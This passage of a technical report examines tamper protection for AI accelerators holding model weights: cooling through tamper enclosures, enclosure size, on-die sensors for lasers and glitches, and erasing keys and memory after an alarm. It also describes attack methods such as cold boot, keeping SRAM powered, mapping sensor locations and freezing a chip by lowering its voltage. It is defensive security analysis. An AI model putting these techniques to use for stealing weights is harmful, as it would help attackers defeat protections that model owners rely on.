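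A rotating mesh would take up too much height in an AI data centre. To turn around a tray 45 cm wide, it has to be at least 45 cm high, about the height of ten of the thinnest trays. Operators pack accelerators tightly to keep the links between them short, so this design would suit a few isolated machines better than a full rack.

### Getting heat through the boundary

A conventional HSM loses heat through its mesh and resin. The temperature difference across such a layer is

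Δ*T* = *PL* ÷ (*kA*)

where *P* is the power, *L* the thickness, *A* the area and *k* the material's thermal conductivity. Götte and Scheuermann take a 5 mm layer of heat-conducting resin over 25 square centimetres, with *k* = 1 watt per metre per degree. Every watt adds two degrees, so a limit of 60 degrees allows only 30 watts. A good processor cooler without the resin could remove 600 watts at the same temperature difference.

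Petrie and Aarne say that NVIDIA's B200 produces 1,200 watts of heat, and some Blackwell Ultra chips produce up to 1,400. With the resin layer, 1,200 watts would in theory make the chip 2,400 degrees hotter than the outside. Petrie and Aarne outline several alternatives for flexHEG.

One option is to put a thin tamper-sensing layer between the chip and its cold plate, the metal block through which coolant flows. Immler's cover is only 0.24 mm thick, but about 0.13 mm of that is plastic insulation, which conducts heat poorly. If the 1,200 watts spread evenly over 25 square centimetres, the insulation would make the chip roughly 300 degrees hotter. A polymer with a thermal conductivity of 3 W/m·K would reduce this to about 20 degrees, and a ceramic such as aluminium nitride to less than one, not counting the joints between layers. A thin layer could therefore work, but it would need different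 materials from those in the covers tested so far.

For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest an enclosure with openings filled with metal-coated foam. Air could pass through the foam, but a tool would have no straight path through it, and a radio system could detect changes to the foam's shape. If the air warms by 15 degrees, each 1,200-watt chip needs about 66 litres of air per second. The foam would have to let that much through without overloading the fans, and the fans would disturb the radio measurements. Nobody seems to have published a test of this combination.

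Liquid cooling needs much smaller openings because water carries far more heat. About 1.7 litres per minute is enough for the same chip if the water warms by 10 degrees. The pipes could cross the boundary through a protective layer similar to the foam. Or the coolant inside could circulate in a closed loop and pass its heat through a metal wall to a separate loop outside, so that no pipe runs from the outside to the chips.

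The closed loop gives an intruder the least to exploit, but the heat exchanger raises the temperature by a few degrees, and the inner pump may be impossible to replace without opening the enclosure. The metal wall also needs an alarm. Götte and Scheuermann mention a 1988 patent for protecting a communication cable by running it through a conduit of pressurised gas. Monitoring the pressure of the inner coolant might similarly reveal a hole, although ordinary leaks would cause false alarms.

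### How large the boundary should be

The enclosure could surround anything from a single package to a room. The surface areas below are rough estimates based on a thin tray 45 cm wide by 80 cm deep and a rack 2.2 metres high.

| Boundary | Surface to protect | Repair | Links that need encryption | Time to deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Under 0.02 m² | Replace the package or board | All links leaving the package | Longest, because the chip maker must change the design |
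| Board | About 0.1 m² | Replace the board | Links to other boards | Shorter if it fits existing boards |
| Tray | About 0.8 m² | Replace or unseal the tray | Links to other trays | Shorter again if it fits standard trays |
| Rack | About 9 m² | Use spares inside, or open the rack | Links to other racks | Short if it fits standard racks |
| Room | Walls, floor, doors and ducts | Staff go in and work normally | Lines leaving the room | Shortest, where a secure room already exists |

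A boundary around the chip leaves an intruder the least surface to attack, and getting through it would probably take specialist equipment such as an ion-beam machine. Manufacturers can also add it early, before other companies handle the chip. The difficulty is that all of the chip's connections have to cross the boundary, including its power supply. The voltage regulators are outside it, on the board, so a chip that uses 1,200 watts at about 0.8 volts draws 1,500 amperes across the boundary. Putting the regulators inside would reduce that to 25 amperes from a 48-volt supply, and would make it harder for an intruder to disturb the chip's own supply.

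A tray can also contain the CPU and its memory modules. An attacker would then have to break into the enclosure to install one of the memory interposers from the 2025 attacks, whereas a boundary around the GPU alone leaves the memory sockets exposed. This makes encryption inside the tray less urgent, though it would still help if someone broke in.

Larger enclosures need more sensors to maintain the same sensitivity. If a single mesh loop covered a tray's 0.8 square metres, bypassing a patch 5 mm square would change its resistance by only 0.003%. Matching the smaller mesh's 0.25% would take about 80 separate loops. A rack would need about 900, plus protection for its doors, cables and pipes. An intruder who gets into a sealed rack may also reach dozens of accelerators.

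Repairs are another cost of size. Suppose 5% of accelerators need a repair each year. The chance that at least one in a sealed group of *n* fails within a year is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

The chance that at least one accelerator fails within a year is 5% for an enclosure holding one, 19% for four and 98% for a rack of 72, where the operator should expect three or four failures a year. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators so that the group can keep working with the enclosure closed. This is easier in NVIDIA's NVL72 rack, where central switches connect the accelerators, than in the grid Google uses for its TPUs, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between others.

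Protection around a larger boundary, such as a tray, rack or room, can be deployed sooner than protection built into the chip. Petrie and Aarne estimate that building new protection into the leading accelerators would take one to four years, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of use for the most advanced AI work, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. An enclosure that fits existing trays or racks could be installed without waiting for a new chip. A data centre can improve the security of its rooms even sooner, although a secure room does not stop the technicians who work inside it.

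A sealed tray is probably the most practical place to start for an operator who expects nation-state attacks. It covers the CPU's memory sockets and can use liquid cooling, and a failure takes only a few accelerators out of service. Petrie and Aarne favour adding a larger enclosure around a protected chip, because attackers would then find it harder to bring an ion-beam machine or a microscope close enough to attack the inner boundary.

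## Detecting intrusion on the chip itself

An attacker who gets through the enclosure still has to expose the chip or disturb its power supply to read anything from it. Sensors built into the die can detect both. Smart cards have used such sensors for years, but a smart card's die covers a few square millimetres. The H100's compute die covers about 800, and its temperature and supply voltage change constantly as it works.

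### Wire shields on the front of the die

An active shield is a layer of thin wires above the rest of the circuit, like a miniature version of the mesh in an enclosure. A transmitter sends bits into one end of each wire and a receiver checks them at the other end. If an ion beam cuts a wire, the receiver gets the wrong bits.

The bits have to be unpredictable. If a wire always carries a 1, an intruder can cut it and connect the receiver to the power supply, which also looks like a 1. With random bits, this gives the right value only half the time. The chance of matching 20 bits in a row is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, so at one bit per nanosecond the alarm almost certainly goes off within 20 nanoseconds. *Cryptographically secure shields* describes a chip that generates the bits with SIMON, a cipher that needs little circuitry, and sends them over independent wires.

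Sending unpredictable bits through a shield's wires does not reveal an intrusion that leaves the connections intact. As with an enclosure mesh, an intruder can bypass part of a wire, using an ion beam, or make a hole narrow enough to pass between two wires. Shi, Asadizanjani and colleagues (2016) conclude that active shields have proved ineffective against such attacks and that extra shield layers cost too much. They propose scanning a chip's layout before manufacture for sensitive wires that a probe could reach.

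On an accelerator, a front shield would also take up space that the power supply needs in the top wiring layers. These layers carry hundreds of amperes from thousands of tiny solder bumps, and the shield would need a gap around each bump.

### Protecting the back

A shield on the front of the die does not protect against an attack from the back. The die is mounted face down, so removing the cooler exposes its bare back, and a laser or ion beam can reach the transistors from there without touching the shield. Nagata and Miki (2024), in *Si Substrate Backside*, describe the back as the open surface of a chip mounted this way. Amini writes in a thesis that meshes and sensors are common but affordable protection for the back is missing.

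AMD's Versal TR chips cover the back with a second die full of sensors. Other designs add less material. *A Novel Structure for Backside Protection Against Physical Attacks on Secure Chips* describes a die with deliberate weak points that make it break if someone thins the silicon. A winding metal track on the back also reveals cutting. Another approach coats the back with an opaque layer and uses circuits on the die to check optically that the coating is still there.

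Miki, Nagata and colleagues built a winding copper wire into the back of a 4 by 3 mm chip (*Si-Backside Protection Circuits Against Physical Security Attacks on Flip-Chip Devices*, 2020). A tiny current flows through the wire to ground. If someone cuts the wire, the current stops, the voltage at the detector rises and a latch records the alarm. The detector consists of three transistors and the latch and takes up 0.0025% of the chip's area. A second wire, held at a high voltage, runs beside the first, so a clumsy attempt to bridge the winding connects the two and also sets off the alarm.

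The detector responded when the group cut the wire with a green laser, but an infrared beam still got through the gaps, which are 10 micrometres wide between 15-micrometre runs of wire. The group proposes putting the most important registers under the copper. This works for a key, but the gaps leave 40% of the back of the chip uncovered. A 10-by-10-micrometre section of gap exposes about 5,000 SRAM cells of the H100's generation.

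At the prototype's spacing, covering the H100's die would take about 32 metres of wire, compared with half a metre on the prototype. A longer wire stores more charge, so its voltage rises more slowly after a cut. With the prototype's current of 150 nanoamperes and one micrometre of insulation, the rise might take around a tenth of a second if the cut is near the far end. A designer could shorten this delay by using a larger current or several shorter wires.

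Heat is less of a problem than in an enclosure. One micrometre of glass-like insulation over the whole die would add less than one degree at 700 watts, and copper conducts heat well. Manufacturing may be harder, because the group thinned the silicon to 40 micrometres, and a die of 800 square millimetres would be fragile and prone to warping at that thickness.

Some of the newest manufacturing processes, including Intel's 18A, put power wiring on the back of the transistors. This should block much of an intruder's view, but the wiring reveals tampering only if the chip monitors it.

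### Voltage, clock and temperature monitors

The simplest monitors compare the supply voltage and temperature with fixed limits. Another circuit compares the main clock with a separate oscillator and can detect when the clock has been stopped, as some laser-imaging attacks require. According to AMD's summary of FIPS 140-3, a level 3 module must either have protection against abnormal conditions or pass tests under them. Level 4 requires both this protection and defences against deliberate faults.

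A fixed voltage limit can miss a very short glitch, so some detectors measure how quickly the voltage changes. Thales' *Voltage Glitch Detector* responds to changes of 0.1 to 2 volts per nanosecond. If an accelerator's supply dips by 0.08 volts over five nanoseconds when a calculation starts, the change is 0.016 volts per nanosecond, too slow to cause a false alarm. An attacker could make a glitch equally slow, though, so the chip also needs a limit on the voltage itself.

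Many research sensors measure how fast the transistors switch, because low voltage and heat both affect this. One such sensor, the ring oscillator, is a loop of logic gates whose output keeps flipping between 0 and 1. The chip counts the cycles over a fixed time. If the oscillator completes one cycle per nanosecond and the chip counts for a microsecond, the count is normally 1,000. A glitch that halves the oscillator's speed for one nanosecond lowers the count by half a cycle, which is too little to notice.

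A delay line can detect shorter disturbances. The chip sends a signal through a row of gates and records how far it gets before the next clock tick. If each gate takes 10 picoseconds and the clock ticks every 590, the signal normally passes 59 gates. If a glitch slows the gates by 10%, the signal passes only 53. A single delay line can miss an electromagnetic pulse or laser aimed elsewhere on the die, because it only detects disturbances that affect its own gates.

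Power consumption is unlikely to prevent designers from using many such sensors. *A 54µW Design-Agnostic Clock, Voltage, and EM-Pulse Fault-Injection Attack Detection*, by Ray, Ghosh and colleagues, describes a detector that uses 54 microwatts. One for each of the H100's 132 cores would use about 7 milliwatts in total.

### Laser detectors

An ordinary light sensor produces a current when light hits it. Engineers have made sensors less than two micrometres across, small enough to fit among logic gates, but each one responds only to light that reaches it directly. These sensors can also miss the longer-wavelength lasers used for probing, because silicon is transparent to that light.

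Heat is a more general sign of a laser. In *Laser Voltage Probing Attack Detection via Leakage Shift Monitoring Without Dedicated Sensors*, Alioto, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use the protected logic itself as the detector. The chip briefly disconnects part of the logic from its supply and measures how fast the remaining voltage falls. A laser warms the transistors, which makes them leak more current, so the voltage falls faster.

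On a 28-nanometre test chip, the signal from an attack exceeded the decision threshold by well over six standard deviations. The circuitry took up 4.35% of the area. The group calls this 13.3 times better than the best earlier design, which implies that the earlier design took up about 58%. Lin and Zhang had also worked on a 2023 design, described in *Laser Voltage Probing Attack Detection With 100% Area/Time Coverage*, that aimed to protect the whole circuit at all times during operation.

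On the H100, 4.35% of the die would be about 35 square millimetres, more than all the cells of its on-chip SRAM occupy. The SRAM would also need a different version of the method, because memory cells lose their data if the voltage falls too far.

*LaserEscape* (2024) used a delay line as a sensor on a 28-nanometre FPGA. The sensor collected readings over 2.56 microseconds, and the response took 223 microseconds. An intruder who needs ten microseconds for each point could read about 22 points in that time, well short of a 256-bit key. The researchers ran the sensor for 21.5 hours with no attack under way. They say its readings are stable only while the surroundings and the chip's workload stay the same, and they did not measure how much of the chip one sensor covers.

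An intruder can turn down the laser to avoid detection, but the attack then takes longer. According to the patent *Detector Scheme for Detecting Laser Voltage Probing Attacks*, the time needed rises with the square of the reduction in power, so an attack at a tenth of the power takes 100 times as long, and an attack that needs more than several hours of exposure fails. A detector that cannot sense the weakest useful beam may therefore still make the attack too slow, because the intruder has to stay below the power it can detect.

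### Measuring the power network

All parts of a package share a network of wires and capacitors that distributes power. Its impedance is the change in voltage that a changing current causes:

|*Z*| ≈ Δ*V* ÷ Δ*I*

A chip can switch test circuits on and off at many frequencies, measure the resulting voltage changes and compare them with a stored record. Physical changes to the package alter the measurements.

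In *BackMon*, Mosavirik and Tajik used this method to detect someone preparing to attack the back of a 16-nanometre AMD chip. They switched off the fan, removed it, then took off the heat sink and the heat spreader. They measured the impedance 110 times at each stage, at four temperatures from −5 to 45 °C, and could distinguish every stage from the untouched state. At 25 °C, two sets of measurements of the untouched board, taken on different days, differed by at most 2.12 milliohms.

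Much of the change came from the chip heating up without its cooling, and a heavier workload also heats a chip. Mosavirik and Tajik found that detection became less certain at higher temperatures, and they expect the same when other chips disturb the supply. They did not report a false-alarm rate. They also expect the method to detect thinning of the silicon, but they had no polishing machine to test this.

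Large accelerators need much lower impedance. If a chip's current can jump by 750 amperes and its 0.8-volt supply may dip by no more than 5%, the impedance has to be below

0.04 V ÷ 750 A ≈ 0.05 milliohms.

The 2.12 milliohm variation in *BackMon* is about 40 times as large. An accelerator could draw a larger test current to allow finer measurements, but this would interrupt or disturb its normal work.

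In *ChipletQuake*, Monfared, Safa and Tajik (2025) applied the idea to a package more like an accelerator's, with three FPGA dies and HBM on a shared interposer. They put 32 sensors and test circuits on one die and used them to check the other dies and the wiring between them. The sensors could distinguish a design with 129 connections between two dies from one with 133. They also detected a small malicious circuit that the researchers had added to an encryption engine on the neighbouring die.

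This is promising for HBM, because a sensor on the compute die might detect a change to the interposer without any new circuitry in the memory stacks. But Monfared and colleagues simulated the tampering by reconfiguring the FPGA. Adding four connections also changes the circuits that drive them, which probably causes a bigger disturbance than a needle touching one wire. They suggest that the method might work while the neighbouring die is active, but did not test this.

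| Prototype | What it detected | Cost or speed | Main limitation for an accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miki and colleagues | A cut in a wire on the back | 0.0025% of chip area for the detector | Infrared light passes through the gaps |
| *LaserEscape* | Optical probing | 223 µs response | Needs a steady workload and surroundings |
| Alioto and colleagues | Laser heating | 4.35% of area | Interrupts power to the protected logic |
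| Mosavirik and Tajik | Removal of the cooling | Seconds for a full scan | Heat and supply noise reduce certainty |
| Monfared and colleagues | Changes to interposer connections and a neighbouring die | 32 sensor blocks | No physical tampering in the tests |

Except for the one that detects a broken wire, these prototypes rely on small changes in heat, timing or voltage, which an accelerator's normal work also affects. All the prototypes need power, so they cannot detect an intruder who removes the cooler while the chip is off. However, turning off the chip erases the weights from its memory. The chip should therefore check itself at start-up, before it receives a new data key.

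### How many sensors a compute die needs

The number of sensors depends on how far away each one can detect an attack. Suppose a laser deposits 50 milliwatts at one point in the silicon. The temperature rise at a distance *r* is roughly

Δ*T* = *P* ÷ (2π*kr*)

where *P* is the power and *k*, the thermal conductivity of hot silicon, is about 110 watts per metre per degree. The rise is one degree at 0.07 mm and only 0.07 degrees at 1 mm. A laser that moves on after ten microseconds warms an even smaller area, because the heat has time to spread only about 0.025 mm.

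In a square grid that leaves no point farther than *r* from a sensor, the number of sensors for a die of area *A* is

*n* = *A* ÷ (2*r*²)

The table assumes that an electromagnetic pulse is detectable 1 mm away.

| Attack | Detection distance | Sensors for a 2 mm² root of trust | Sensors for an 800 mm² compute die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse | 1 mm | 1 | 400 |
| Laser held on one point | 0.07 mm | About 200 | About 80,000 |
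| Laser moving every 10 µs | 0.025 mm | 1,600 | 640,000 |

If each sensor took up 100 square micrometres, 80,000 of them would cover 8 square millimetres, or 1% of the die. 640,000 would cover 8%, a serious loss of computing area. The sensors also need wiring and calibration, and each has to fit between tightly packed circuits.

A designer could instead put most of the sensors near the keys, the encryption engines and the settings that control the memory firewall and test ports, because an intruder who reads or changes any one of these may get the whole model. If these parts occupy 10 square millimetres in total, the 0.07 mm spacing requires about 1,000 sensors.

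The rest of the die could have fewer sensors, because someone stealing weights with a laser has to scan a large area. If sensors cover 1% of the memory and an intruder who doesn't know where they are visits 1,000 random places, the chance of missing them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. But every chip of the same design has its sensors in the same places. An intruder who can take several chips apart to map the sensors, such as a state, could avoid that 1% and might still get a usable copy of the model.

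### Thresholds under a changing load

A chip with more sensors also needs a higher alarm threshold to keep false alarms rare. Suppose 80,000 sensors each take a reading every ten microseconds, or eight billion readings per second in total. If their random errors follow a bell curve, a threshold six standard deviations above normal produces about eight false alarms per second. A threshold of eight standard deviations produces about one every two days, and nine produces about one every 35 years.

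A root of trust with 200 sensors and a threshold of eight standard deviations would have one false alarm every two and a half years. The compute die has 400 times as many sensors, but if the errors really follow a bell curve, its threshold needs to be only about one standard deviation higher.

Sensor readings in a working accelerator are unlikely to follow a bell curve. When thousands of arithmetic units start at once, the voltage drops across a whole region, and the readings from all the sensors there change together. The same calculation repeats many times a second, so a reading that is rare on an idle chip could be routine on a busy one.

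Temperature causes a similar problem. If a sensor slows by 0.1% per degree, a laser that warms it by one degree changes the reading by 0.1%, while a workload that warms the die by 40 degrees changes it by 4%. A fixed threshold set above the normal range could fail to detect the laser whenever the chip was running cool.

Comparing neighbouring sensors removes much of this variation. If a workload lowers both readings from 1,000 to 960, their difference stays at zero, while a laser that slows only one of them changes the difference. But one compute core may be multiplying matrices while the next is waiting for data, which makes neighbouring readings differ even without an attack. The comparison would have to account for which cores were busy and what difference to expect.

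The chip could also take sensor readings while a core pauses briefly. The supply voltage settles within microseconds, so a core that pauses for ten microseconds every ten milliseconds loses 0.1% of its working time. Heat takes much longer to spread, about 15 milliseconds over one millimetre of silicon, so a short pause helps a voltage sensor far more than a heat sensor.

Designers could test such thresholds by running real AI workloads on thousands of chips and recording every reading. They would also have to attack some of those chips while they ran these workloads, since a detector that never gives a false alarm may be too insensitive to detect an attack.

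### Reusing reliability sensors

Large processors already contain sensors for reliability. Droop detectors measure sudden falls in the supply voltage, and the chip can then slow its clock for a few cycles so that calculations still finish in time. Thermal sensors help control the fans and clock speed, and trigger a shutdown if the chip overheats.

Intel has adapted one of these circuits, the tunable replica circuit, for security. It originally monitored voltage droops, temperature and ageing. The circuit sends a signal through an adjustable row of gates between two storage cells. If the signal arrives late, something has slowed the circuit or shortened the clock cycle. Many glitches make a processor skip an instruction by causing the same kind of timing failure. SoS-VO's *Intel Introduces Protection Against Physical Fault Injection Attacks* reports that Intel changed the monitoring configuration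 and calibrates the delay for each chip, which is the key to avoiding false alarms.

Intel put the tunable replica circuit in the security engine of its 12th-generation Core processors. InfoconDB's *Fault-Injection Detection Circuits* (2022) describes it as Intel's first active detection of fault-injection attacks in high-volume products. This is good evidence that a reliability circuit can work as a security sensor in ordinary computers, but weaker evidence that it can do so in an accelerator's compute cores, because the security engine is a small part of the chip with a more predictable workload. Nemiroff and Tokunaga (2022) also say in *Tunable Replica Circuit for Fault-Injection Detection* that the circuit is meant to detect only voltage, clock, electromagnetic and thermal attacks that leave the package intact.

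An accelerator's droop detectors could similarly be used against voltage glitches. They are fast enough, but the chip would have to distinguish an attack from the ordinary voltage dips they were built to handle. An adaptive clock might defeat some glitches on its own by slowing down before a calculation fails.

Thermal sensors are less useful against lasers. At the 1 mm distance in the estimate above, a laser changes the temperature by only 0.07 degrees, which would be indistinguishable from normal fluctuations. The sensors could still detect the loss of a cooler, and the chip could compare their readings with its power use to recognise a cooler that no longer fits properly.

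Reusing reliability sensors for security also requires changing who controls them. Firmware or an administrator may be able to adjust their settings, so an intruder who controls the server could raise a limit or switch off an alarm. Sensors used for security need locked settings and a direct connection to the circuit that responds. AMD already sells a block for some of its FPGAs that monitors the test port, erases keys and accepts alarms from other sensors, but the system's builder has to integrate it.

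No single sensor covers every attack in this group. MITRE, an American research organisation, says that combining hardware and software defences can work better against fault injection than using any one alone. For an accelerator, the most practical early approach is probably to reuse the droop and thermal sensors across the die, add dense laser and glitch detection around the keys and security settings, and check the back of the die for cuts. Reusing sensors needs the least new silicon, while protecting the back requires changes to how the chip maker manufactures or packages the die.

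## Erasing data once tampering is detected

A tamper alarm only helps if another circuit makes the data unreadable before the intruder gets to it. On a running H100, that data includes several kilobytes of keys, about 118 MB of plaintext on the compute die and up to 80 GB in HBM. The circuit can destroy the keys in nanoseconds, but overwriting the HBM takes tens of milliseconds and needs power, which the intruder may be able to cut off.

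### From the alarm to unreadable data

When a sensor detects tampering, it sets a latch, a small circuit that keeps the alarm on after the disturbance has passed. The latch triggers a response controller. The controller should immediately block the chip's external connections, such as PCIe, NVLink and the test ports, because an intruder who has glitched a security setting could already be exporting data from memory. At the same time, it should erase the keys, since they are small and each can unlock a great deal of data.

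Erasing a key also means erasing its copies and the round keys derived from it. AES expands a 256-bit key into 15 round keys totalling 240 bytes, and anyone who reads two consecutive round keys can work out the original. Each encryption engine may have its own copy of the key, and firmware may have left others in its working memory. The CPU also has a copy of every key it shares with the GPU, so the tamper alarm has to reach the CPU too.

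Next, the controller has to stop the compute cores, which would otherwise keep fetching weights into memory it has just cleared. It can then clear the SRAM and registers. Suppose each block of SRAM has 1,024 rows, and the hardware writes zeros to one row of every block per clock cycle. At 1.7 gigahertz, this takes

1,024 ÷ (1.7 × 10⁹) ≈ 0.6 microseconds.

A designer might clear the blocks in groups over a few microseconds to avoid a surge of current. NVIDIA does not appear to have said whether the H100 has hardware for this. The clearing it describes publicly happens after a reset and relies partly on firmware.

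HBM comes last because it takes the longest.

| Data | Amount | How to erase it | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys and round keys | Kilobytes | Reset the registers | Nanoseconds |
| SRAM and registers on the compute die | 118 MB | Overwrite all blocks in parallel | 1 microsecond |
| Plaintext in HBM | Up to 80 GB | Overwrite | 24 milliseconds |
| Encrypted data in HBM | Up to 80 GB | Destroy the key | Nanoseconds |

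### Overwriting high-bandwidth memory

Plaintext has no key to destroy, so the chip has to overwrite it. Filling all 80 GB of the H100's HBM at full speed takes

80 GB ÷ 3,350 GB/s ≈ 0.024 seconds.

If the GPU uses its full 700 watts during that time, it needs about 17 joules. A capacitor of capacitance *C* charged to a voltage *V* stores ½*CV*², so at 48 volts the GPU needs

*C* = 2 × 17 ÷ 48² ≈ 0.015 farads,

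or 15 millifarads. This assumes that the GPU can use all the stored energy, but voltage regulators stop working once their input falls too low. If they need at least 40 volts, the capacitor has to be about 48 millifarads, which makes it roughly the size of a drinks can.

The 700 watts is probably too high, because the cores have stopped by then. Writing to HBM takes very roughly 4 picojoules per bit, or under 3 joules for 80 GB, and leakage in the rest of the chip might add a few more joules.

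Newer GPUs have more memory but also write to it faster. Overwriting Blackwell Ultra's 288 GB would take 36 milliseconds at 8 TB per second and use about 50 joules at 1,400 watts. Rubin has the same capacity, and overwriting it would take 13 milliseconds at the 22 TB per second that VentureBeat lists.

NVIDIA's GB300 racks already store about 65 joules per GPU to smooth out swings in power demand. That would be enough energy to erase the data, but it is stored in the rack's power supplies, so an intruder who pulls out a tray disconnects it. The energy reserve for erasure and its wiring therefore have to be inside the tamper boundary. O'Gara and colleagues list a secure power source among the components for AI hardware that enforces rules.

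Memory makers could also speed up the overwriting by adding a command that clears entire rows inside the stack. A DRAM chip opens a whole row of cells at a time, about a kilobyte, but its data lines carry only a small part of the row in each transfer. The H100's HBM has about 80 million rows. With some 2,500 banks working in parallel and 50 nanoseconds per row, clearing them all would take 1.6 milliseconds. But clearing so many rows at once might draw more current than the stack can supply, so the real time could be several times longer.

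### If the intruder cuts the power first

Without a reserve, the GPU has only the energy in the capacitors on its board. Suppose these add up to 10 millifarads on the 0.8-volt core supply. At 700 watts the chip draws about 875 amperes, and the time for the voltage to fall by 0.1 volts is

*t* = *C*Δ*V* ÷ *I* = 0.01 × 0.1 ÷ 875 ≈ 1.1 microseconds.

Below that voltage, the circuits may no longer work reliably. In one microsecond, the chip could destroy the keys and perhaps clear the SRAM, but even at full speed it would overwrite less than 4 MB of HBM. The rest of the model would stay in HBM until the memory cells lost their charge.

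An intruder can defeat an HBM overwrite by disconnecting the power, unless the designer has put several joules of energy storage out of the intruder's reach. Each accelerator in the tray needs its own share of that storage.

### Destroying the key instead

Cryptographic erasure avoids most of this problem. The chip generates a random key at start-up, uses it only to encrypt its HBM and never sends it anywhere. When the alarm goes off, the chip destroys the key, and everything in the HBM immediately becomes unreadable. This works regardless of the memory's capacity, and the HBM needs no further power. The owner still has the encrypted model file and can load it on another chip.

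The chip still has to erase every copy of the key. The roughly 120 AES engines estimated earlier each hold 240 bytes of round keys, which makes about 29 KB to erase. Engines that use counter mode also prepare pads in advance, and the chip must also erase the unused pads because each can decrypt one block.

With the HBM encrypted, everything the chip must erase is on the compute die. Erasing it in one microsecond at 700 watts takes 0.7 millijoules, about 24,000 times less than overwriting the HBM. A capacitor of 0.6 microfarads at 48 volts stores that much energy, and one this small could fit inside the package. This is a strong reason to encrypt the HBM, in addition to protecting it against probing, especially as the encryption engines need little chip area.

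Certification rules allow this approach. According to AMD's summary, level 3 of FIPS 140-3 requires erasing only unprotected secrets, so encrypted data can stay where it is.

Destroying the key also protects encrypted data that the intruder has already copied from the HBM, which overwriting cannot do. But the intruder can study that copy for years, and a shortcut in the encryption, such as the related pads in *SeDA*, would still leak information after the key was gone.

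Someone who recorded the encrypted PCIe traffic while the model was loading could decrypt it later with the session key from the GPU, so the chips should replace that key and erase the old one as soon as loading finishes. In designs such as ITX, the accelerator receives the key to the model file itself and should erase that key once it is no longer needed.

### Clearing memory between users

Accelerators that several customers share already need to erase SRAM during normal operation, because one customer's program could otherwise read data left by another's. *Obsidian* (Banerjee, Wei et al., 2024) describes how Sesame, an earlier research design, does this. When users switch, special instructions start a hardware block that clears the accelerator's scratchpads, the SRAM beside the arithmetic units. The block clears only the locations that held secret data, which saves time and energy.

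*Obsidian* spreads the clearing of data over the computation. Its compiler, which prepares a model to run on the chip, determines when a calculation will use each piece of data for the last time, so the chip can clear it then. If the accelerator switched users after every layer, there would be 22.8% less data to clear at each switch on a cloud accelerator and 11.2% less on a smaller device.

Routine clearing can wait for a layer to finish, and it relies on software to mark which data is secret and on a steady clock and power supply. An emergency response can't count on any of these. The two designs don't clear main memory because they encrypt it. They are meant to stop a later program from reading the scratchpads, but an intruder with a probe may already be reading them.

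A chip maker could use the same circuits for routine clearing and for erasure after tampering, provided that the tamper alarm can start them directly and make them clear every memory location. Routine clearing leaves less data for an intruder to find, but the benefit is small on a busy accelerator because new weights can refill a core's memory within about ten microseconds.

### Data that survives a loss of power

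Turning off a memory does not erase it immediately. An SRAM cell stores a bit in a loop of transistors that holds its state while powered, and some charge remains for a while after the power is cut. This charge leaks away more slowly in the cold, so the data lasts longer.

Designers of security modules long assumed that SRAM kept its data without power only below about −20 °C, and they set their temperature alarms accordingly. Sergei Skorobogatov of the University of Cambridge tested this in *Low Temperature Data Remanence in Static RAM* (2002) and found it was no longer true. The temperature at which a chip kept 80% of its data for one minute without power ranged from −50 °C to room temperature. Even chips of the same type from the same manufacturer could differ, probably because manufacturers did not control this property.

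An attacker can sometimes recover data from SRAM more effectively by keeping it powered than by cooling it. Many processors have separate power supplies for different parts of the chip. In *SRAM Has No Chill* (2022), Mahmod and Hicks kept the SRAM's supply on while the rest of the processor restarted, and recovered data from caches and registers with 100% accuracy. A tamper response that relies on a restart to clear the SRAM would fail against this attack.

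DRAM, the type of memory in HBM stacks, stores each bit as charge on a tiny capacitor. The memory controller refreshes the charge many times per second because the weakest cells would otherwise lose their data, but most cells hold their data for much longer. *Lest We Remember* (Halderman et al., 2008) measured how long ordinary computer memory kept its contents without power. At normal operating temperatures, all the data disappeared within 2.5 to 35 seconds, depending on the module. At about −50 °C, less than 1% of the bits had changed after ten minutes. In liquid nitrogen, 0.17% had changed after an hour.

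Halderman and colleagues also showed that a key can survive partial erasure. Because the round keys all come from one original key, each contains information about the others. The group could reconstruct a 128-bit AES key in a fraction of a second after 15% of the bits in its round keys had decayed. A tamper response that clears only some of the round keys may therefore leave the original key recoverable.

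Later processors scramble data on its way to memory, mainly for electrical reasons. *Cold Boot Attacks Are Still Hot* (Yitbarek et al., 2017) found that the scrambling in then-recent Intel processors with DDR4 memory did not prevent cold boot attacks, and recommended encryption instead.

Nobody appears to have published measurements of how long HBM keeps data without power. An intruder cannot unplug an HBM stack and move it to another computer, as Halderman's group did with memory modules. The intruder would instead have to restart the same package and get past the H100's memory scrub, or reach the stack's own test connections.

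Heat also helps the defender, because leakage in DRAM roughly doubles with every ten degrees. Memory at 80 °C should therefore lose its data about 23 times as fast as memory at 35 °C. For the modules from 2008, this shortens the range to between 0.1 and 1.5 seconds. If HBM behaves similarly, an intruder who cuts the power to a hot accelerator has very little time before the data is lost, but would have more if the package were already cold. An alarm for low temperatures or a missing cooler therefore protects the HBM, even though it erases nothing.

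### Traces of data held for years

Memory that stores the same value for a long time can keep a trace of it even after an overwrite, because the constant voltage slowly changes the transistors. In 1997, Ross Anderson and Markus Kuhn reported on a bank's security module from the late 1980s that had kept the same master keys in SRAM for years. When someone switched it on again, about 90% of the relevant bits took their old values.

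Those keys were for DES, an older cipher with 64-bit keys that include eight check bits. Six wrong bits out of 64 leave about 75 million combinations, which a computer can try quickly. With a 256-bit AES key, the same error rate gives around 26 wrong bits and about 10³⁵ combinations, far too many to try. But the round keys might provide enough information to find the right key if they had been in the same registers for as long.

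Weights are unlikely to leave such traces in the compute die, where new data replaces them every few microseconds. Keys are more likely to leave them, because they can stay in the same registers for months. A chip can prevent this by generating a new HBM key at each restart and storing long-lived keys with every bit inverted half the time.

*Chypothermia* (Dana, Butler et al., 2026) points out that attacks on such traces usually require the intruder to run software on the chip afterwards, so firmware checks at start-up help against them. Dana's group developed an attack that reads the chip's memory directly, so those checks do not help against it.

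### Freezing the chip before it can respond

That attack builds on *Chypnosis* (Mitard, Monfared and colleagues, 2026), which showed that an intruder can stop a chip from erasing its data by lowering its supply voltage very quickly. At roughly half the normal voltage, transistors become too weak to switch one another, so the clock stops. Registers and SRAM need less voltage to keep their contents, so the data remains. *Chypnosis* calls this state hibernation.

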